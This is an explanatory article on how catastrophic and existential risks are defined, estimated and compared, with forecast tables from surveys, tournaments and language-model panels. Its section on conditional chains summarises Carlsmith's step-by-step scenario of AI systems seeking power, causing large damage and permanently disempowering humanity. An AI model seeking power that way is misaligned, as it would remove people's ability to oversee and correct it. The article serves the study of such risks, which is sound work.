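# Comparing catastrophic and existential risks: probability estimates and early warning indicators

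## What is being compared when risks are compared?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of the people alive. The hazards, or sources of danger, that researchers discuss most are nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Most of these would leave survivors, but a few might leave none, or leave survivors who never rebuild. Researchers in a small academic field, along with some professional forecasters, estimate the probability of such events, either as a percentage by 2100 or as one chance in so many thousand per century. Governments, charities and researchers can then compare these estimates when deciding where to direct effort.

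Risk estimates often measure different things. One may be the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and another the chance that nobody survives. Anyone comparing the risk from AI with the risk from nuclear war first needs to know what each estimate measures.

### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Extinction, the plainest of the outcomes, means that no humans remain. Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the thing to fear is premature extinction. Forecasters tend to count outcomes with a small number of survivors as extinction too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast risks of this kind, and a world population below 5,000 counted as extinction, according to an account of the results that Hadshar wrote with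 the institute.

Existential risk covers more than extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies the term to any threat of premature extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a widely quoted set of risk estimates, lists three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Greaves gives three examples that don't require extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, and advanced civilisation might never re-emerge. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed without hastening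 extinction.

These definitions depend heavily on permanence. A collapse, in which most of the world's economic and technological capacity disappears, is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds. Bostrom expects that people eventually would, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who calls a collapse permanent needs to explain what would prevent recovery. Permanence is also hard to verify. Greaves points out that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain it would last. This is one reason to prefer head counts in forecasting questions.

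"Global catastrophe" is the loosest of the terms. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population. With some eight billion people alive, the second death toll is about eighty times the first. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets only the first threshold. Most forecasting studies use the stricter threshold and add a time limit. The 2022 tournament, for example, required more than 10% of people to die within five years. The essay *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies.

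Most existential catastrophes are also global catastrophes. An exception is a lasting dystopia, which could arrive with little bloodshed, as *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out, and would then be existential without killing a tenth of humanity. A global catastrophe that killed a billion people would not be existential if humanity recovered.

One reason to keep the terms apart is moral. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for a billion years. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. Greaves cautions that Parfit's conclusion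 depends on contested ethics. It follows naturally if the goodness of the world is the sum of all the welfare in it, but much less clearly on views that give moral weight mainly to people who will exist anyway.

The other reason, which holds whatever one's ethics, is that the order of the hazards can change with the threshold. Any ranking therefore has to specify how many deaths it concerns. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, gave a median probability of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. For extinction the order reversed, with medians of 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Dividing extinction by catastrophe suggests, roughly, that they expected about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to lead to extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh's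 review supports the low nuclear figure. Smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests for years and starve billions, but extinction requires the death of virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause that directly.

### The four parts of an estimate

A risk estimate has to specify four things: the threshold of harm, the event that causes the harm, the period in which that event may happen, and the conditions that the estimator assumes. Two estimates are comparable only when all four match, which they rarely do.

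| | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Ord in *The Precipice* |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI | "Unaligned AI" |
| Threshold | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia |
| Period | By 2100 | By 2120 |
| Conditions | None stated | Allows for serious efforts to reduce the risk |
| Estimate | 0.38% | About 10% |

Ord's figure is about 26 times the other. Much of that gap may be real disagreement, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two numbers alone. Hadshar warns against comparing them directly because Ord's definition is strictly broader and his period is twenty years longer.

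It can even be unclear which event an estimate refers to. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird could not establish what Ord's "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that pursue goals of their own against their operators. It might also include well-meaning systems that make a disastrous mistake, obedient systems used by a malicious person, or systems that upset the balance between nuclear powers without anyone intending it. If Ord meant only the first, his estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than the 10% he gives for unaligned AI.

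Hazards also overlap. In a forum discussion titled *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, SJ Beard, a researcher at Cambridge, worried less that a natural pandemic would kill everyone than that it would break down order in a country with nuclear weapons and leave the weapons insecure. This scenario could be classed as a pandemic risk or a nuclear risk, so a list of hazards might count it twice by including it under both headings, or omit it because the compilers of each heading left it to the other.

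The conditions attached to an estimate can change it as much as any other factor. After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that supposition, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without it, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, so quoting the 1% without its condition more than quadruples the forecast.

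### Risk as things stand, and risk after people respond

Estimators often don't say how much they assume people will do to protect themselves. An estimate may describe the danger if people go on protecting themselves about as much as they do now, or it may be a prediction that already allows for whatever people will do once the danger grows.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) generally assume "business as usual". They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, though they allow that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile. Ord instead assumes that humanity will recognise the danger and do a good deal about it, and he puts the total risk for the coming century at one in six. On business as usual, he would have put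 it at about twice that, or one in three.

We need an estimate of the risk without a policy to judge what the policy is worth, and a prediction of the actual risk to judge how worried to be. But a prediction can change the outcome, since people alarmed by a high estimate may act to reduce the risk, making the estimate too high.

An estimate of a risk can fall because people reduced the risk or because researchers learned that it was already lower than they had thought. Writing about climate change some years after his book, Ord distinguishes the two. People cut emissions below the path they would otherwise have taken, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found evidence that temperature responds to emissions less strongly than many had feared, which lowered the estimate without changing the risk itself.

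### Yearly risk and century risk

Some authors state risk per year and others per century. Where the yearly risk stays constant, conversion is simple. If the chance of disaster in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The risk over the century, P, is whatever remains:

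P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

The formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100) converts a risk over a century, P, to a yearly risk, p. Ord's one in six leaves a five-in-six chance of avoiding catastrophe. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, so the yearly risk is about 0.18%. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates lists 0.19% for the same claim, only because it rounds one in six up to 17% before converting.

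Dividing the risk over a century by a hundred gives nearly the correct yearly risk when the risk is small, but underestimates it when the risk is larger. For example, a yearly risk of 1% produces a 63% risk over a century, rather than 100%, because a catastrophe that ends the world can happen only once.

The same method adjusts for unequal periods. If the annual risk is constant, Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a hundred years becomes about 8% over eighty. The extra twenty years therefore explain very little of the difference between his estimate and the superforecasters'.

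The formula assumes a constant rate, which is reasonable for some hazards but not others. Asteroids arrive at about the same average rate from century to century. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war are also close to a steady rate. Spread evenly, their 4% by 2100 implies about 0.4% by 2030, and they gave 0.5%. For an AI catastrophe, their 2.13% by 2100 would imply about 0.2% by 2030, but they gave 0.01%, about a twentieth of that. They evidently placed nearly all the danger in later decades, when more capable systems might exist, and an average yearly figure for AI would not show that.

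Assuming a constant rate can also mislead over very long periods, when uncertainty about the rate matters far more than it does over a lifetime. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, as a device for weighing future welfare against present welfare. This amounts to 9.5% per century. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 years, as a commenter in the forum discussion observed. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, the average is still 0.1% and the risk over the first century is nearly the same, at 9.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about one half.

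### What a probability means when the event happens once

We cannot repeat the twenty-first century many times and count how often disasters occur. Beard and colleagues distinguish two notions of probability. The first is based on how frequently an event has occurred in past observations. The second, which prevails in the study of existential risk, treats probability as a degree of belief. Researchers start with an initial judgement and use Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in.

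Bostrom describes the probability of a risk as the belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a person outside who cannot tell, and staying out may be the sensible choice. The probability describes what the evidence supports, so finding paw prints can change it without any change in whether the lion is there.

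Someone who states a probability as a degree of belief must still give reasons, which others can attack, and keep the numbers consistent. For example, nobody can coherently think a war is more likely to kill everyone than to kill at least a tenth of humanity. A single outcome cannot settle whether a probability was right. If someone says 10% and the event does not happen, that is consistent with both 10% and 1%. The available test is calibration, which means checking whether events a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, but there have been too few catastrophes for this test.

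### Four terms and a house fire

The terms "base rate" and "conditional probability" also recur in the literature. A sensible estimate of the chance that a particular house will burn down this year starts with the base rate, which is how often similar houses have burned in past years. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true, such as the chance of a fire given that a tenant smokes in bed.

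A risk factor changes the probability of a disaster without itself being the disaster, as old wiring does for a house fire. The distinction matters especially for climate change. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand over the century. But Aird's database also records Ord's rough guess that total existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower in a century without climate change, partly because international tensions would ease.

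A canary indicator is a measurable sign, observable in advance, that a disaster has become more likely or closer. For a house fire, a socket that feels warm is one such sign. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground, because bad air overcame the birds before the men. An indicator need not cause the disaster, so cooling the socket with a fan would only remove the warning, while rewiring the house would make a fire less likely.

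## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

Human extinction has never happened, so researchers have to estimate its probability from indirect evidence. Some reason from how long humanity has lasted, or from smaller disasters of the same kind. Others break a catastrophe into steps, model how a system might fail, or ask people who know the subject. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether its results help people choose policies). Of the sources they reviewed, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument.

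### Inference from survival

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which limits how dangerous nature can be. Suppose the chance of natural extinction in any one year were 1 in 14,000. The chance of surviving 200,000 such years in a row would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

or about one in 1.6 million. Either our ancestors were astonishingly lucky or the yearly risk was lower. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this reasoning to set a ceiling on all natural risks together. They don't need a list of hazards, so the ceiling covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

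A less demanding standard of proof gives a lower ceiling. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 10%, so higher rates are unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers that ceiling to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three ceilings come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The calculation gives the chance of our surviving this long at a given rate, but estimating the probability of the rate itself also requires a prior belief about it.

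The ceiling applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen since prehistory. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which they never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the highest of the three ceilings. The ceiling still gives some guidance on natural risks that modern life has increased. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would need to explain how modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

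Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, object to inferences of this kind because observers can only find themselves on worlds that have survived. Suppose 100 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a vast eruption in some period and a 10% chance of surviving one. About 50 planets have no eruption and about five have one and survive, so only five of the 55 planets still inhabited have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from that frequency would put it at 9%, when it was 50%.

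Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their ceiling against this objection. They assumed that a new species must pass some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that passed the step in time would have done so very quickly, and their scientists would find a history of only about 1,000 years, whereas ours find one of 200,000. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, allowing for the objection raises the strictest ceiling by a factor of only about 1.2. The reasoning fails if science cannot arise until nearly 200,000 years have passed, because every scientist would then find a long history whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before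 such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the historical record needs no correction. He imagines a man who flips a coin to learn its bias while his dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that the dog barks. If the dog stays silent throughout, the silence gives the man no further information about the coin once he has counted the heads, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were. In the same way, once geologists have counted the eruptions, our survival gives them no further information about the eruption rate. Given that we survived, a quiet record suggests a true rate higher than the one observed, but survival is also more likely where eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel. His argument requires us to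 treat our own survival as evidence, much as a Martian watching the Earth would. Those who reject it still have the other reply, and under either one the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction hardly changes.

The doomsday argument also starts from the length of human history, but it uses no information about hazards. It assumes that we live at a random point in humanity's whole history, past and future. There is then a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it, in which case a species 200,000 years old has at most about 5,100 years left. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Results vary this much because authors disagree about choices such as whether to count years or people. Beard and colleagues give the argument their lowest grade on everything except accessibility, though they accept that it might provide a starting belief to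 revise with evidence.

### Extrapolation from smaller events

Epidemics, eruptions and solar storms come in many sizes, and the small ones are common enough to count. If the sizes follow a regular pattern, researchers can extend it to estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record. The estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

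A hypothetical hazard kills at least one million people once a decade and at least ten million once a century. A power law and an exponential distribution can both fit these two frequencies exactly, but they give very different estimates for larger disasters. Under the power law, every tenfold increase in the death toll makes the event rarer by a constant factor, in this case ten, so the hazard would kill at least a billion people about once in 10,000 years. Under the exponential distribution, every additional nine million deaths makes the event ten times rarer, so it would kill at least 100 million people only about once in a trillion years.

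Researchers have to choose which curve to assume. Beard and colleagues describe one study that assumed a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, and another that assumed an exponential distribution for influenza pandemics. The largest events would show which curve is right, but they have the fewest records. After comparing his own result with another researcher's, the geophysicist Jeffrey Love wrote that the chance of a solar storm like the great one of 1859 lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

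A short record may also contain no large event. An asteroid strike with a yearly chance of 0.4% has about a two-in-three chance of not happening in a given century, and someone who looked only at a century without one might conclude the risk was negligible. Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, proposes counting near misses as well. Asteroids that pass close to the Earth are evidence about how often one will hit.

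Conditions also change. Laboratory safety has generally improved, so old accident rates may be higher than today's. Air travel, megacities and factory farming may make the present danger greater than past epidemics would suggest.

Even a reliable frequency is not enough to estimate existential risk. As Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) pointed out in his published reply to the review, an estimate needs both the probability that an event occurs and the probability that it is severe enough to cross the chosen threshold. Geologists can date past eruptions, but they cannot determine from the dates alone whether a modern society would recover from the next one.

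### Chains of conditional probabilities

Some catastrophes have no smaller relatives to count. An estimator can then set out the steps that lead to one and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Martin Hellman used a chain of four events to estimate the chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war.

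Estimates based on the same chain of events can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues compare two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

The best-known chain for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

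| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do seek it | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
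| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the probabilities of the steps can produce a revision of that size. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5% to 12%.

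Critics object that long chains bias the product downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One outcome cannot show that 2% was wrong, but there are good reasons to suspect that such products are too low. Forecasters who hesitate to call any step nearly certain lower the total by adding steps, since ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. They may also struggle to estimate a step as if the earlier ones had already happened. On Carlsmith's numbers, AI systems are fairly unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage. If they did, people would have learned that the systems were more dangerous, or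 their makers more careless, than expected, and the probability of the next step should reflect that. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because survival will look unlikely if an estimator lists everything humanity must get right to survive and multiplies those probabilities. Carlsmith's chain is therefore more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who disagree about the total can check whether they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems or about whether people could contain the damage.

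### Surveys, Delphi rounds and tournaments

Every number in Carlsmith's chain is one person's judgement. The simplest improvement is to ask many people and take the median. If each person has some information and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel. But independence is hard to achieve among researchers who attend the same conferences, where organisers often survey them, and a bias that everyone shares does not cancel.

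Multiplying the median estimates for successive steps can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction by this route. But multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying each person's survey answers before taking the median avoids this problem.

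In Roger Cooke's "classical" approach to expert elicitation, experts answer test questions with known answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. This approach has outperformed simple averaging in several studies. However, no set of test questions covers human extinction, and nobody knows how far skill on nearer questions carries over.

The Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, has experts revise their judgements over two or more rounds. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it, then the experts answer again. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds more easily and a famous participant is less able to dominate. But some participants may move towards the group just to avoid standing out, and the result still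 depends on whom the organisers invited. A newer procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) drops the search for consensus. Participants argue with one another directly, then submit final estimates anonymously for the organisers to combine.

Careful questioning can also draw out knowledge that a survey would miss. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. They tended to dismiss the idea, so a questionnaire might have recorded a series of zero probabilities. Manheim challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then asked what properties such a disease would need. Afterward, only one specialist still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

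Forecasting tournaments select people by how accurate their forecasts have been. The Good Judgment Project had more than 2,000 people forecast world events and graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Some people did consistently well across subjects, and the most accurate forecasts came from combining everyone's answers with extra weight for the best scorers. The best scorers' advantage shrank considerably on questions more than 12 months ahead.

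Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to forecast much further ahead than that. They first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams where each side tried to persuade the other. They revised their numbers along the way, and the organisers reported medians for each group. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so participants also predicted what the other forecasters would say, which the organisers could check at once. This rewards people for understanding the other forecasters' views, which may be wrong.

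Prediction markets on human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Beard and colleagues suggest markets in near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon. Winners could collect on those bets, and the prices would provide evidence about the larger risk.

### Risk models from engineering

Engineers also estimate the chance of disasters that have not happened, such as the meltdown of a particular reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use fault trees for this on a large scale. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several failures must coincide, the analyst multiplies their probabilities; if any one would be enough, the analyst adds them and subtracts any overlap.

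Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two independent safety systems that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000. But if both need a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. Bayesian networks extend fault trees to include such dependencies. Each part of the network has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the parts that influence it, and the analyst can update the whole network as evidence arrives.

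Researchers are now adapting these techniques to AI. In one approach, they take a scenario such as a cyberattack and use past incidents to set baseline estimates for the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that each step succeeds and the resulting damage. Experts then judge how much an AI system's test results should change each estimate, and a computer samples repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

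*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists examined the remaining obstacles to modeling AI risk. Reactor engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a plant can fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. A risk model therefore covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, and its estimate of the total risk may be only a lower bound. Such an estimate could be enough for choosing between two safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

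The parameters in a model of AI risk also tend to be correlated. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too, yet most current models treat such abilities as independent. Correcting this is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and each added link needs its own estimate. Most models are also static, describing one attack against one defence, whereas attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days. Jackson and colleagues note that developers could build these responses into a model, but doing so would add further uncertain parameters.

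The inputs to these estimates are also weak. Standard AI tests show whether a capability exists, but they show little about how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Expert judgment fills the gap, but few experts know both AI and the field under attack. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which is inexpensive but somewhat circular when the goal is to assess the danger from similar systems.

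The hardest problem is validating the models. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened. Modellers can still test parts of a model, for example by running controlled trials of how much AI help improves a novice hacker's results. They can also build several models on different assumptions. If the models disagree about the size of a loss but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker can use the ranking.

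### Which method suits which hazard

No method scores best on all four of the review's criteria. The three best overall are Bayesian networks, adapted versions of large scientific models, and Delphi-style structured elicitation, but all three are difficult for a small group to carry out. Baum thinks there is a general trade-off, with easier methods producing poorer results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this but reply that researchers could easily improve on both counts. For instance, many authors don't report how uncertain they are, though doing so would take little extra work. Baum also questions whether a number is always necessary, since a measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

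Where a number is needed, the available evidence largely determines the method.

| Hazard | Main evidence | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and eruptions | Geological and astronomical records, human survival | Observed frequencies, the survival ceiling, models of asteroid orbits |
| Natural pandemics | Smaller outbreaks | Extrapolation, epidemic models |
| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory accidents, past attacks | Chains, extrapolation, structured elicitation |
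| Nuclear war | Crises and near misses | Chains, fault trees, structured elicitation |
| Climate change | Physical measurements and models | Adapted climate models, with elicitation for extreme outcomes |
| AI | Capability tests, incidents, no catastrophe | Structured elicitation, chains, risk models for specific kinds of misuse |

The methods grow more speculative towards the extreme end of every hazard. Climate models, for example, rest on well-tested physics but were not designed to study catastrophe. When a run produces extreme warming, researchers disagree about whether to treat the result as a warning or a model failure.

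Beard and colleagues think researchers could apply most of the methods far more widely than they do. They single out AI, where estimates had usually come from unstructured surveys, and recommend structured elicitation instead. Experts would then have to give reasons that others could challenge, and readers could see how far the experts disagreed, though this would not supply the missing evidence.

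## What do the published estimates say side by side?

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Later estimates of the total risk run from 1% to about 17%, and the newest forecasts mostly concern a different outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. The sources differ by large factors on the size of each risk but agree on some of the rankings.

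### Estimates of extinction, 2008 to 2022

Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents how likely each hazard was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, and everyone. The median estimates for a natural pandemic were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. For superintelligent AI they were 10%, 5% and 5%, which suggests that respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on and kill the rest. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, also had a median of 5% for extinction. Concern about nanotechnology has since faded. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, left it out of a 2024 table of possible catastrophes that included an alien invasion and the shutdown of a simulated universe.

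Ord's 2020 estimates are one person's judgement. After AI, the largest parts of his one in six total are engineered pandemics and man-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen, at one in thirty each. *The Precipice Revisited*, his 2024 review of the main hazards, describes a fall in climate risk and a rise in the risk of nuclear war because of the war in Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was much larger. It had 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Sources differ on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the 80 and 89 are probably swapped.

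The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments, hoping that the two groups would learn from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. At the end, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. These totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

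| | Oxford survey | Ord | Tournament superforecasters | Tournament experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2008 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Threshold | Extinction | Extinction, permanent collapse or permanent dystopia | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
| Period | By 2100 | By 2120 | By 2100 | By 2100 |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
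| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards | – | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% | – | – |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% |

The experts' 3% for AI is the median of 29 AI specialists, whereas their 6% for all causes is the median of experts from every field, so the two figures don't show that one group attributed half the risk to AI. The superforecasters' two figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament. Participants gave those forecasts without first debating them in teams, because the organisers' funders feared that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information.

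The experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points because the AI estimates are larger. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 shorter-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records so far give no reason to prefer one group.

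The superforecasters' figures for the five hazards in the table also add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. The organisers asked about the total separately, and medians of separate questions need not add up. But some forecasters may also have left room for hazards that had no question of their own, as Ord did explicitly. Samotsvety's forecasters did so too, giving "the unexpected" a 21% chance of killing more than a million people in some year of the next ten, even after trying to list everything that could plausibly go wrong. That 21% is close to their figures for war and for natural pandemics.

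### Forecasts of a global catastrophe, 2022 to 2026

The tournament's forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Two newer sources cover the period since. The first is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer a new set of questions every few months. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results, including forecasts that are much higher if AI advances quickly. The figures below are not conditional on the speed of progress.

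The second source is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four language models forecast the same kinds of event. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the unweighted median of their forecasts and repeats the exercise regularly. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, from 10 September 2026.

| Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | Tournament superforecasters | Tournament experts | LEAP experts | AIRO language models |
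|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | 2022 | May–June 2026 | September 2026 |
| AI, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| AI, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |
| Nuclear war, by 2100 | 4% | – | – | – |
| Natural pathogens, by 2100 | 1% | – | – | – |
| Engineered pathogens, by 2100 | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| Other natural hazards, by 2100 | 0.05% | – | – | – |
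| Any cause, by 2050 | 3.85% | – | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 10% | 19% |

The LEAP experts put the risk from AI over the century at 5%, compared with 12% from the tournament's experts, even though AI systems improved enormously between 2022 and 2026. This does not show that experts changed their minds, because the two studies recruited different people. For the period up to 2030, the LEAP experts gave 0.3% over the remaining four and a half years, while the tournament's experts gave 0.35% over about eight years. The newer figure therefore implies a yearly risk about 50% higher.

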